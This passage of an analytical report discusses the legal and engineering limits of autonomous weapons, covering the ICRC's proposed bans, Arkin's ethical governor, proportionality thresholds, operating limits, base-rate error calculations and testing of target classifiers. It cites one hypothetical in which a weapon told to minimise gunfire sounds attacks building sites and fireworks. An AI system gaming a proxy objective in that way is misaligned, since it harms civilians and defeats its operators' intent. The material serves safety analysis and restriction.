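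The third premise is too strong for a supervised weapon. A supervisor who sees a bus pull up can still cancel the attack, and the law requires people to do everything feasible to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. The premise holds when the link is down or when the weapon acts too fast for the supervisor to intervene.

Taken literally, "every strike the system might make" would rule out nearly all weapons, since any shell might land short. The ICRC avoids this by asking only about reasonably foreseeable changes and, elsewhere, by asking for "a reasonable degree of certainty" about effects. The argument is therefore one of degree, but the ICRC doesn't say how much certainty is reasonable or how many outcomes are too many.

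The user does not have to picture each strike separately, but the number of *legally different* outcomes has to be small. If tanks are the only things in the zone that can trigger the weapon, and nobody else is nearby, one judgement about tanks covers a hundred strikes. A ship's gun firing at missiles over empty sea has very few legally different outcomes. A weapon that hunts armoured vehicles in a desert has a few more, and the same weapon in a town has so many that no commander could honestly claim to have considered them all.

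So the argument supports strict limits but not a ban on every autonomous weapon. The ICRC wants to ban only those that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and to restrict the rest.

The ban on unpredictable weapons might cover the running example. The ICRC names weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely candidates, which on a broad reading would include any trained classifier. Its reasoning is most persuasive against systems that keep learning after activation, because the weapon can change after the user has assessed it. A classifier whose internal numbers stay fixed always gives the same answer to the same image. It may be wrong about images unlike those in its tests, which is a reason to limit where people use it but doesn't show that every use would be indiscriminate.

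### The case for banning anti-personnel systems

Commanders can reduce the number of legally different outcomes by shrinking the zone or shortening the mission, but this works much less well when the targets are people than when they are tanks. A soldier in a trench can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds if a wound incapacitates him. However tight the limits are, the user who activates the weapon cannot know whether the soldier will be a lawful target when the weapon detects him.

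The ICRC's proposed ban, from August 2026, would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and any other weapon whose target profile represents a person. It would not cover a weapon that destroys a tank with a crew inside, because its target profile describes the tank.

There is a precedent in landmines. States first tried restrictions, in 1980 and again in 1996, including fencing and monitoring. Most of them decided that this was not enough for mines that a person sets off, and banned those in 1997, while anti-vehicle mines stayed lawful. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of person-hunting weapons. (Objections from human dignity are separate, and do not depend on how well the weapon works.)

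The legal argument for the ban is not conclusive. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" without a significant risk of violations, which is weaker than saying that there are none. It also presents the ban as an addition to existing law. A critic could question whether a sealed, minefield-like barrier known to both sides is unpredictable. Restricting the weapons to targeting objects would reduce the problem but not remove it, because tank crews can also surrender.

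Specification writers still have a strong reason to leave people out of the target profile. A requirement to spare surrendering soldiers has no agreed test, and excluding people removes most of the need for one. The ICRC says a ban would work best before anyone develops these weapons, but if the manufacturer's account of Bakhmut is right, they already exist.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made the best-known attempt to put these rules into software, with funding from the US Army Research Office. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes an "ethical governor", named after the device that kept steam engines within safe bounds. It sits between the part of the robot that proposes actions and the weapons, and every proposal to fire has to go through it.

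In the group's notation, a proposed response ρ must satisfy

$$\rho \notin P_{\text{l-unethical}}$$

where $P_{\text{l-unethical}}$ is the set of lethal responses that the rules forbid. If ρ is in that set, the governor replaces it with an acceptable alternative or with doing nothing. All the difficulty lies in saying what belongs in the set.

The governor does this with a list of constraints. Each constraint is a prohibition or an obligation, and has a source in the laws of war or the mission's rules of engagement, a description in ordinary English and a logical formula. The ban on attacking cultural property, for instance, becomes a formula that is true when the system has identified a target and the target is near a cultural landmark. As long as people have authorised lethal force and taken responsibility for it, the governor works through these questions:

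1. Has the system identified the target with enough certainty? If not, it holds fire, and may manoeuvre for a better look.
2. Is any prohibition true? A single one blocks the attack.
3. Is at least one obligation true, meaning that the rules of engagement call for force here? If none is, the system holds fire.
4. Is there a weapon and a firing position that would keep civilian harm acceptable? If not, it holds fire.

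This design is sensible because the system fires only if every answer favours firing, and when a prohibition blocks an attack, the operator learns which one. An engineer can also read the constraints one at a time, as with Harpy's signature library.

The last question concerns proportionality. The governor searches the available weapons and firing positions for a combination likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. Arkin's group followed the philosopher Michael Walzer, who holds that attackers must actively try to reduce civilian deaths. The prototype then compared the expected harm with a limit based on the target's military necessity, which people had rated from 1 to 5. It allowed no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. The group described these values as hypothetical.

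They tested the governor in simulation. In one run, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. Its controller proposed firing, but the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, and reported that reason. In a second run, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor rejected firing positions that would have damaged either building and found one that spared both but risked killing whoever was in the taxi. The table allowed that risk at the necessity level people had set.

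The runs show that the logic works when its inputs are true, which the simulation guaranteed. The funeral run also ended well partly by luck, since the governor held fire because of the cemetery. The landmark rule would not have protected the same mourners in an open field. Their safety would then have depended entirely on whether the system noticed civilians among them and counted them correctly.

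Arkin and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They assume accurate target discrimination but describe it as beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expect machines to surpass people at it eventually, because machines can have more sensors and process data faster. Recognition has improved a great deal since then. But one branch of the algorithm, which directs friendly forces to take a prisoner, begins with the condition that the target has "surrendered" or is "wounded". The governor relies on a person or another system to establish that fact, which is the hardest part of the job.

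Arkin's group also built a component that compares the actual civilian harm after each strike with the estimate. If the harm was clearly worse, the component raises a score that the group calls "guilt". As the score rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. Once the score passes its maximum, the robot cannot fire again until people have reviewed what happened, unless an operator takes responsibility for overriding the block. The idea is useful because a tester can check whether a robot stops attacking after unexpected civilian harm, provided that somebody can see the harm. However, the weights in the prototype were arbitrary, and the same deaths produce a lower score when the mission is more important.

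Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon meant to use the architecture. He said that "you just finish the project, hand it in," and get little or no feedback.

### Weighing lives against advantage

The main objection to automating proportionality is that the rule compares things with no common unit. Expected civilian deaths can be counted, at least in principle, but military advantage might be a road reopened or an enemy attack delayed. The law forbids "excessive" harm without specifying how much harm a given advantage justifies. Two conscientious commanders could disagree about whether destroying one tank is worth the likely deaths of two bus passengers, and no measurement would settle the disagreement.

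Arkin's table doesn't resolve this objection, because people do the weighing before the drone takes off. They decide that a level 3 target justifies medium damage and which level this convoy belongs at, and the software looks up the result. That may be a good thing, since their decisions are at least written down.

Both sides of the comparison can change after that. Destroying a tank that blocks the only road out of a town is worth a lot to the attacker only while the road matters. On the civilian side, the ICRC would count foreseeable indirect harm without any fixed limit in time or distance. Destroying an escort vehicle on the canal bridge might also damage the bridge, and farmers may need the bridge or the canal for years.

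One reply is that the law binds the people who use a weapon, so the weapon itself need not judge proportionality. The United States has taken this position in its submissions to the expert group. The ICRC agrees that the obligations fall on people and bases its own argument on that premise. The reply refutes the claim that an autonomous weapon is unlawful merely because it cannot understand proportionality, since a rifle cannot understand it either. But the commander must still judge proportionality when activating the weapon, before knowing which tank it will find or who will be near that tank.

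The law-of-war scholar Michael Schmitt suggests that commanders can fix conservative thresholds for civilian harm beforehand, so that the machine only has to check whether a strike stays within them. This works best when the threshold is zero. If the weapon must hold fire whenever it detects anyone who might be a civilian inside the danger area, and its detection is good, the expected civilian harm is close to zero. A strike that harms no civilians cannot cause excessive harm, so nobody has to weigh civilian harm against the target's military value. The drawback is that the weapon will forgo some attacks that the law would have allowed.

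Thresholds above zero are much harder to defend. "Accept up to two civilian deaths per tank" is just as easy for a machine to check, but the commander chose that figure with a particular situation in mind. If the situation changes and the tank no longer matters, the weapon can stay within its threshold and still carry out an unlawful attack. A commander who wants a threshold above zero would need to keep the mission very short or have a person reassess the situation before each strike. A specification for a weapon that attacks without individual approval should probably allow only a threshold of zero.

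### Precautions, and the civilian who arrives late

The rule of precautions contains several duties, some of which are easier to turn into requirements than others. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, pick the target that endangers civilians least when several are equally useful, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

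Some of the laws of war can be written as ordinary engineering requirements. For example, "confirm the target in three separate images before firing" is a checkable form of target verification. The requirement to do everything "feasible" to verify a target is harder to specify, because the word covers whatever is practically possible in the circumstances. If a second drone was available to take a closer look, three images from the first may not have been enough, and a person has to decide whether they were.

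A commander chooses the weapon before any condition on the machine applies. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from taking a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a remotely piloted drone could have done the same job with a human looking at each target, the commander may have to use the drone. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask, for every scenario, whether the autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one used for the same effect. A specification can require the commander to record an answer, but a test can't show that the answer was right.

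Suppose a bus drives into the zone ten minutes after activation. The commander did not know about this bus, but if an open public road runs through the zone, it was reasonably foreseeable that a bus might come. On the ICRC's reasoning, the commander needed to address that risk before launch by closing the road, choosing another zone or using a weapon that holds fire when traffic is near.

The duty to cancel an attack applies when it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful. If the weapon's camera records a bus carrying civilians, but no person is watching and no rule uses the information, it isn't clear that anything has become apparent to anyone. A force should not be able to avoid the duty by not looking. The specification should therefore require the weapon to suspend the attack at any sign of unexpected civilians and, where there is a link, alert an operator who can end it.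 The ICRC says that built-in features such as self-deactivation do not fulfil the duty by themselves, so a person should also be watching wherever that is feasible.

### The weapon in the marked zone

In the running example, this gives fairly strict conditions. The target type, originally "armoured vehicles", is now a list of named tank types.

| Rule | What a machine or its operators can check | What stays with a human |
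|---|---|---|
| Distinction, for objects | The classifier scores the object above the threshold as a listed tank type; no listed type has an ambulance version | Whether every such tank in the zone will be a military objective for the whole period |
| Distinction, for people | No target profile represents a person; the weapon holds fire if it detects people outside the tank | Whether a crew is surrendering or wounded |
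| Proportionality | The weapon detects no people or unlisted vehicles within a set distance; the tank is not on or near a bridge, hospital or other marked site | How large the distance should be, which sites to mark, and whether the remaining risk is excessive |
| Precautions | Repeated images agree; the weapon suspends the attack if visibility falls below the tested level; an operator can cancel | Whether another weapon would be safer, whether to warn civilians, and whether the mission is still worth continuing |

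A tank alone on open ground passes every check, and the commander's advance judgement very probably covers it. The weapon does not attack a bus that carried troops an hour ago, because buses are not on the target list. For the same reason, it would not have attacked the bus an hour ago, when it was a lawful target. If the bus stops beside a tank, the distance check also blocks an attack on the tank. If a tank's crew climbs out with their hands up, the weapon holds fire without having to determine why they are outside. It would also hold fire if they had got out to repair a track, even though a human attacker would not be required to.

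None of the checks in the table would detect a crew trying to surrender from inside the tank, perhaps by turning the gun away or radioing the other side. Either a person has to be able to intervene, or the commander has to accept the risk knowingly.

The ICRC says that activating a weapon against a type of military vehicle would be an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. If tests showed that the classifier sometimes mistakes a loaded lorry for a tank, using the weapon where such lorries drive could be unlawful from the moment of activation, even if it hit only tanks. The commander therefore needs to know which objects the classifier confuses, as well as its average accuracy.

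Several of the checks also depend on detection. The classifier in the running example labels a bus, a child and a haystack all as "other". To hold fire near civilians, the weapon therefore needs a second learned component that finds people and civilian vehicles, including ones half hidden by trees or smoke. The dangerous mistake for this civilian detector is missing a person, whereas for the tank classifier it is reporting a target that isn't there.

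## Limits on where, when and against what the system may act

Operating limits are useful because a detector that sometimes misses people does less harm where few people are present. Tight limits can prevent wrongful strikes even if nobody improves the classifier.

Engineers of self-driving cars use a close equivalent, the operational design domain, which aviation has since adopted. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) quotes the European aviation regulator's definition of the domain as the conditions under which a learned component "is specifically designed to function as intended", including restrictions on environment, place and time of day. A driver-assistance system's domain might be motorways by day in good weather. Safety claims cover only operation inside the domain. Outside it, nobody can assume that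 the system's safety guarantees still hold, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025).

Limits on a weapon also serve a legal purpose by keeping the possible outcomes few enough for a commander to judge in advance. A desert road at noon may offer ideal conditions for the classifier and still be full of refugees. A specification therefore can't base its limits only on the conditions in which the classifier performed well.

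### What each limit prevents

The limit on target types guards against attacks on unauthorised targets. Testers can compare the target list loaded into the weapon with the one the commander approved, then drive similar-looking vehicles past the weapon. The limit works best when no civilian object resembles the target. The ICRC points out that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon set to detect the signature of a particular military submarine. Specific tank types are nearly as distinctive, although excavators and some farm machines also run on tracks.

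The limit on area keeps the weapon away from people and objects that the commander never considered. The code that enforces the boundary needs a margin. If the position reading can be wrong by 200 metres and fragments can fly another 100, the code has to block any engagement within 300 metres of the boundary.

The limit on duration addresses information that goes out of date. The longer the weapon is active, the more likely it is that a road has reopened or a village has filled with people. A time limit is easy to test but harder to choose, because two hours may be too long on a road that refugees use and needlessly short in an empty desert. Such limits have a precedent in a 1907 convention on naval contact mines, cited by the ICRC, which required mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them.

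Limiting the number of engagements also limits how many times the weapon can repeat a mistake. Testers can check the counter by presenting the weapon with more targets than it may attack. For a swarm, the limit has to apply to the whole group, since twenty weapons with three engagements each could make sixty attacks. The Convention on Cluster Munitions uses a similar numerical limit, exempting certain weapons from its ban if, among other conditions, they carry fewer than ten submunitions, each built to engage a single object.

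Excluding civilians from a zone reduces both the risk of mistaking a civilian vehicle for a target and the risk of killing bystanders in an otherwise correct strike. But no instrument measures the number of civilians in a zone, so people have to make sure it is clear of them by watching the area beforehand, closing roads, putting up barriers and continuing to watch.

Limits on weather and sensor conditions keep the classifier within the range where testers have measured its performance. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that requirements for autonomous systems are often too broad, too narrow or untestable. For example, "use only in good visibility" is untestable, but it could be replaced with "use only when a named instrument has measured visibility above three kilometres in the last ten minutes", which can be tested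 and which an auditor could check against the records afterwards.

Limits like these are easier to write in a controlled setting than in combat, where the system's designers cannot control how a target such as an enemy tank is positioned. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an image-recognition system for railways for which experts accepted a rotation of up to 30 degrees either way and a shift of up to 5 millimetres in the position of the photographed piece. According to the paper, detecting departures from such bounds is feasible.

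Engineers may set a limit that they cannot check, even in civilian research. Dario and colleagues studied a system that finds runways in images taken during landing. Its specified domain was clear daylight without fog or rain, but the image records contained no weather data, so the monitor checked only the aircraft's position and angle. Only about 64% of the 12,212 training images were within the limits on position and angle.

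### The same classifier in two places

Suppose the classifier in the running example flags 95% of the tanks that pass and 0.1% of other vehicles, and the weapon attacks everything the classifier flags. These figures are illustrative.

On an open road, 10,000 vehicles pass during the mission and 10 of them are tanks. On average, the weapon attacks 9.5 tanks (95% of 10) and about 10 other vehicles (0.1% of 9,990). Slightly more than half of its attacks hit the wrong vehicle, although the classifier identifies about 99.9% of the vehicles correctly.

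Now suppose the commander keeps civilians out, and only 20 vehicles pass, 10 of them tanks. The expected number of correct engagements is still 9.5, but the expected number of wrong ones is 0.01, so about 0.1% of engagements are wrong.

In general, if *p* is the share of passing vehicles that are targets, *s* the share of targets that the classifier finds and *f* the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags, then

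$$\text{share of engagements that are wrong} = \frac{f(1-p)}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

Closing the road reduced this share by a factor of nearly 500. To get the same result on the open road, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate a thousandfold, to about one in a million. Even a tenfold cut, itself a real achievement, would leave more than 9% of engagements wrong. The setting can therefore matter more than the classifier, and a buyer can learn very little about how many strikes will be wrong from a manufacturer's claim of 99.9% accuracy.

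Limits on time and number reduce the total harm, but each strike is just as likely to be wrong unless the limits also change which vehicles the weapon encounters. If traffic is steady, halving the duration halves both the correct and the wrong engagements, so the share that is wrong stays at about half. A limit of four engagements on the open road would mean about two wrong strikes instead of ten.

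### What the calculation assumes

Errors tend to repeat for similar vehicles. The expected number of wrong engagements is ten whether or not errors are independent, but some reassuring conclusions that people might draw from that figure assume independence. Suppose the 0.1% comes entirely from one model of lorry, which the classifier flags every time. Most days might then pass without a mistake, until a convoy of thirty such lorries arrives and the weapon attacks all of them. Requiring three images to agree would cut the false-alarm rate from one in a thousand to one in a billion if errors were independent between images, but the rate stays at one in a thousand if the classifier mistakes the lorry for a tank in every image.

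The 0.1% is also an average over ordinary traffic, but a closed zone has no private cars. The ten other vehicles there may be recovery vehicles, engineering machines and military ambulances, some of which look a lot like tanks. The National Academies report warns that error rates rise when cases that were rare in training become common. If the classifier flags 10% of these vehicles, the weapon makes about one wrong engagement for every 9.5 correct ones, and the benefit of closing the road largely disappears. Some of these vehicles may be lawful military objectives, but ambulances are not.

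No one knows the exact share of civilians, and it can change within minutes, for example if a hundred civilian vehicles get past a roadblock. The enemy also affects it by deciding how many tanks to send, and may withdraw them all.

| Situation | Tanks | Other vehicles | Correct engagements | Wrong engagements | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 10 | 9,990 | 9.5 | 10 | 51% |
| Open road, false-alarm rate ten times lower | 10 | 9,990 | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5% |
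| Closed zone | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| Closed zone, 100 civilian vehicles get in | 10 | 110 | 9.5 | 0.11 | 1.1% |
| Closed zone, classifier flags 10% of other vehicles | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5% |
| Open road, tanks have left | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

The bottom row is the most worrying, because every strike is wrong even though the classifier has not changed. In a closed zone without tanks, every strike would also be wrong, but the expected number would be only about 0.01. A specification should therefore limit the expected number of wrong engagements as well as their share. It should also limit the number and kinds of other vehicles that the commander may accept in the zone, and require someone to check before activation that the actual traffic is within those limits.

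### Knowing when the weapon has left its limits

A weapon can detect a breach of its limits on area, duration and number of engagements with only a position reading, a clock and a counter, as long as these work. Limits on weather are harder to check. The National Academies report gives the example of a driver-assistance system that uses satellite positioning to determine whether it is on a motorway and computer vision to measure light and detect fog. If the computer vision is a learned component, it will make errors, and so will the breach detector that depends on it.

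A learned detector that flags when the system has left its domain is also difficult to train. Engineers have to collect examples of all the ways the system could leave its domain, then choose a setting that catches nearly every departure without too many false alarms. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) leaves neural-network detectors out of its method because a learned detector would need training, assurance and an operational design domain of its own. Checking that domain with another learned detector would raise the same problem again, and the chain ends only when some limit depends on an instrument simple enough to check directly, such as a clock or a light meter.

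The classifier can also be wrong when the system is inside the limits. In the runway experiment, the model made errors on about 20% of the 2,212 test images, and roughly three quarters of the images with errors had passed the check on position and angle.

### Detecting unfamiliar objects

Engineers can add out-of-distribution detection, a check that compares each image with the training data and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. This could be useful if a type of vehicle missing from the training data drives into the zone.

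Most methods for detecting unfamiliar objects reuse the classifier. Some measure its confidence in its answer. Others measure how far the image's features, the lists of numbers the classifier computes from it, lie from those of the training images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither measurement shows whether an object is unfamiliar. A classifier trained to separate tanks from lorries can do so without learning what distinguishes a tank from a combine harvester. If the harvester shares the features that set tanks apart from lorries, the classifier may label it a tank with high confidence.

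Their experiments support this. They trained a model on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A method based on features scored 0.537 at telling the dogs from familiar images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also tested confidence-based methods on 14 larger image models. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, these methods wrongly accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

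An "other" category, like the one in the running example, is only a partial remedy. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards, porcupines and an "other" category made up of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as "other", presumably because they resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Larger models trained on more varied images do better. Hodge and colleagues report that researchers using the vision-language model CLIP detected unfamiliar images that closely resembled familiar ones with over 90% accuracy when they supplied the names of the unfamiliar classes. This method would help with a combine harvester only if someone had thought to include it among those names.

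An alarm may also fail to predict whether the classifier will make errors. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), including researchers at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained classifiers on simulated radar images with heavy artificial noise and examined four of them in detail. When they removed the noise, the detector flagged between 48% and 92% of the images as unfamiliar, depending on the classifier, yet accuracy remained high. It flagged only 16% to 32% of real radar images, but accuracy on those was lower. It did flag every image of random noise and every photograph of household-type objects, so the method can catch gross mismatches.

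Combining several monitors helps, but it also leads to many false rejections. Dario and colleagues combined the check on position and angle with a check on basic image properties, such as brightness, and another on the model's internal features. Together, the three monitors rejected about half of the images that caused errors. They also rejected images that the model had handled correctly, and these made up 31% of all images. The group considers this rate too high for safety-critical use.

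A weapon can tolerate more false alarms than a landing aircraft, since it can usually hold fire safely. But if a monitor performed as well on the open road as on runways, wrong engagements would fall from ten to about five and correct ones from 9.5 to about six, so nearly half of all engagements would still be wrong. Applying runway figures to tanks is crude, but this error rate is far higher than the 0.1% in the closed zone.

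The check on image properties was also unreliable in bad weather. It rejected every picture under heavy blur, but with a moderate frosted-glass effect, the model failed on 39% of images and the check caught fewer than a sixth of the failures. According to the National Academies report, a measured error rate for novelty detection assumes that the novelties in the test resemble those the system will encounter later. Nobody can check that assumption before deployment, so engineers cannot fully measure such gaps in advance. A specification can treat an alarm as a reason to hold fire, but it shouldn't permit an attack just because the check raised no alarm.

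### When nothing can sense the boundary

The exclusion of civilians is the most valuable limit in the calculation and the one the weapon is least able to check. When a weapon cannot check a limit well, people have to enforce it from outside or replace it with a narrower limit that an instrument can check. For example, a commander might close the only road, keep a drone watching it and authorise the weapon for twenty minutes at a time. "Daylight hours" could replace "adequate light", though this would rule out some usable evenings. If neither approach is possible, the specification should not permit that use. Hodge and colleagues describe a similar practice in civilian engineering, in which safety engineers may remove a part of the domain that they find is poorly covered.

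US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, as excerpted in the department's guidebook, already requires the military organisation that owns a weapon to provide for monitoring that identifies when changes in the operational environment require more testing. This monitoring could reveal over several months that the enemy has adopted a new vehicle, but it would not stop a strike ten minutes after a road fills with refugees. To prevent that strike, a person or machine has to detect the change during the mission, and the engagement protocol has to state what the weapon does next.

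### Whether tight limits make the weapon useless

The military objection to these limits is that, if they are tight enough to be safe, they might exclude the situations in which the weapon would be most useful. An army wants a weapon that finds its own targets because soldiers don't know where the enemy is, or because jamming has cut the link to a human pilot. If soldiers can seal a zone, clear out the civilians and watch every road, they may be able to find the tanks and attack them with something else. Closing a road also takes time and may warn the enemy.

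Long-standing defensive systems show that autonomous weapons can be useful under tight limits. Militaries have for years bought and used ship-mounted guns against incoming missiles, and active protection systems, which intercept projectiles aimed at a vehicle. Most autonomous weapons in service already operate within tight limits, as the ICRC's account of current practice shows. The defensive systems are useful because they react quickly, where a person may be too slow to aim at a missile, even though they are allowed to attack almost nothing else.

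The reply works less well for a weapon that hunts tanks. A gun that defends against missiles can be limited to that one type of target with almost no loss to the defender, because the missiles come to it and few civilian objects look or move like them. A weapon that hunts tanks has to search for them, often across ground where civilians live. The ICRC also says that existing conditions of use are not uniformly effective, and that militaries are starting to use these weapons against more types of target and in more situations.

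Still, the objection is weakest where the limits do the most good. On the open road in the example, the weapon fires half its ammunition at the wrong vehicles, which is a poor result even for a commander who cares nothing about the law. The hard cases are in between, such as a road with 1,000 vehicles and ten tanks, where about one engagement in eleven would be wrong and there might be no other way to stop the tanks. The Department of Defense guidebook offers an approach to such cases called task-based certification. Testers first certify a system for a few tasks and add others as evidence accumulates, much as human operators earn qualifications in stages. They might start by certifying a weapon to attack tanks in an empty desert and never certify it for the road.

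## Requirements on the learned component itself

Even in an empty desert, the weapon may meet a recovery vehicle or a military ambulance as well as a tank, and only the classifier can tell them apart. Two test teams could easily disagree about whether a classifier met a requirement to "recognise enemy armoured vehicles", because the requirement gives no error rate, distance or light level and doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake. The word "enemy" adds a further problem, because opposing armies often drive the same types of tank, and training on appearance can't enable a classifier to distinguish one army's tanks from the other's.

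### From a hazard to a data set

In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021) set out a method for turning such a phrase into something engineers can check. Their examples are civilian, mostly cars and medical scans. The first three of the method's six stages lead from a hazard to a data set.

Engineers first identify a way the component could contribute to harm. In the running example, the weapon attacks a vehicle that isn't a listed tank because the classifier reported it as one. They then write a requirement that doesn't mention machine learning, such as "when a vehicle is within range, the component shall report a listed tank only if the vehicle is one". They also take the rest of the system into account at this stage. If ordinary code confines the weapon to a closed zone, they can tolerate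 more mistakes per vehicle from the classifier than they could on an open road. A human supervisor may also let them require less of the classifier, though Hawkins and colleagues want engineers to allow for people's tendency to defer to machines.

The next stage turns the requirement into quantities that engineers can measure. In one of the York examples, "identify pedestrians" becomes a rule that the box drawn around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole person. This step always loses some of the intended meaning. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people intend and what they manage to write down the "semantic gap".

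For the weapon, the translation can start from *W*, the expected number of wrong engagements that somebody will accept per mission. If the zone contains $n_k$ vehicles of kind *k*, none of them targets, and the classifier wrongly flags a share $f_k$ of them, then the requirement is

$$\sum_k n_k f_k \le W$$

assuming that the weapon attacks whatever the classifier flags. With ten other vehicles in the zone and *W* set at 0.01, the average false-alarm rate must be no more than 0.1%.

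Engineers still need a separate rate for each kind of vehicle, because a low average over ordinary traffic can hide frequent errors on ambulances.

AMLAS cannot supply *W* because it takes the acceptable level of risk as an input from experts in the field or from regulators. The UN, American and British documents on these weapons don't specify that level.

In the third stage, engineers write requirements on the data, under four headings:

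- Relevance: the images should resemble what the weapon will see, from the same kind of camera at similar heights.
- Completeness: the images should cover all the conditions that the operating limits allow.
- Accuracy: the labels should be right. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after specialists settled disputed labels by adjudication instead of majority vote.
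- Balance: no important group should be scarce. Their warning here is a model for predicting kidney failure, whose training data came overwhelmingly (93.6%) from men.

The engineers then need three separate sets of data: one for development, one for the developers' own tests and one for verification. A different team collects the verification set and looks for realistic cases that will make the model fail. It keeps these cases from the developers, who might otherwise train the model to pass those particular cases.

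*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the whole method to a pedestrian detector in a car's emergency braking system. That system can only brake, so a false alarm usually causes a needless stop, whereas a false alarm in the weapon may kill someone.

### Four sample requirements and their faults

Requirements for the running example might look like this, with illustrative figures:

1. *False alarms.* The classifier shall report a listed tank for no more than one in 1,000 vehicles of each other kind expected in the zone, while finding at least 95% of listed tanks.
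2. *People.* The civilian detector shall find at least 99% of people within the set distance of a target, including people who are partly hidden.
3. *Conditions.* Both components shall meet these figures at every distance, viewing angle and light level within the operating limits.
4. *Data.* Each listed tank type and each other kind of vehicle shall appear in the training images on every type of ground found in the zone, in similar proportions.

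The false-alarm requirement includes the 95% floor because a classifier that never reported a tank would otherwise pass. The requirement limits errors per vehicle, but test sets usually consist of separate images, and a camera may take 500 images of one lorry as the weapon approaches. If the classifier raises one false alarm per 1,000 images and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm for that lorry is about 39%. Testers therefore have to measure whole approaches, which takes far more work than scoring separate images. The requirement also covers only vehicles "expected in the zone", which means someone has to list them, and it sets no limit for a vehicle that isn't on the list.

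The requirement on people is flawed because labellers can mark only the people they can see. If smoke hides a man completely, no label records him, so the test does not penalise a detector that misses him. Testers could avoid this by staging scenes and recording where everyone stood.

Angle and light level vary continuously, so engineers cannot test every value and have to divide each range into bands. The number of combinations grows quickly. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a classifier for 43 road signs, where seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction make 16,856 combinations. Engineers would have to state which combinations they left out and why leaving them out is safe.

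Engineers can balance the data only on features that someone recorded. For example, they may record the type of ground but overlook that one unit photographed all the tanks with a newer camera.

### Meeting the letter and missing the intent

Suppose the engineers fix all of that. The classifier can still pass every test for reasons that have little to do with recognising tanks.

One cause is that training rewards agreement with the labels, which are only a proxy for what people want. A burnt-out tank is labelled "tank", so a classifier that reports it is scored as correct, even though destroying a wreck usually achieves nothing. A plain count of errors also ignores how much each one matters. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is much less dangerous than misreading it as 70. Engineers can penalise some errors more heavily in training, but then someone has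 to decide how many missed tanks to accept to avoid mistaking one ambulance for a tank. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a more dramatic hypothetical case, in which a weapon told to minimise the sound of gunfire starts attacking building sites and fireworks. This would require a system that chooses its actions to improve a score, which an image classifier does not do.

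Another cause, for which there is good experimental evidence, is a misleading cue in the data. MSTAR is a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, and modern networks name about 99% of them correctly. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicle in every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and trained a network on what was left. It still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) attributes this kind of cue to the texture of the ground and the similar contrast between vehicles and their surroundings. A network shown only the vehicle scored 98.5%, so the vehicle alone is enough for accurate recognition. But a score of 99% on the full images doesn't show whether the network relied on the vehicle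 or its surroundings.

Shaya found out by changing the scene, a case of distribution shift. A second data set contains 40 models of civilian vehicle imaged by radar in five places. A network trained on the two simplest places scored 96.8% on held-back images from them and 22.8% on images from the other three. When the network was given only the vehicles, its score in the new places rose to 30.8%, so the background had been causing errors. But more than two thirds of the answers were still wrong, so the background explains only part of the failure. These figures don't carry over directly to the weapon in the running example, which uses a camera and has to tell a tank from everything else, an easier task than naming one of 40 models. But a fall of 74 points is large enough that no one should assume a score from one place holds in another.

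Accuracy also depends on the angle of view. Shaya kept the amount of training data fixed and tested the network at angles it had not seen. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. When only a few models lacked training images from the test angle, accuracy on those models fell from 22.4% to 9.0% at the 45-degree gap, and the network misidentified 89.5% of their images as models it had seen from that angle.

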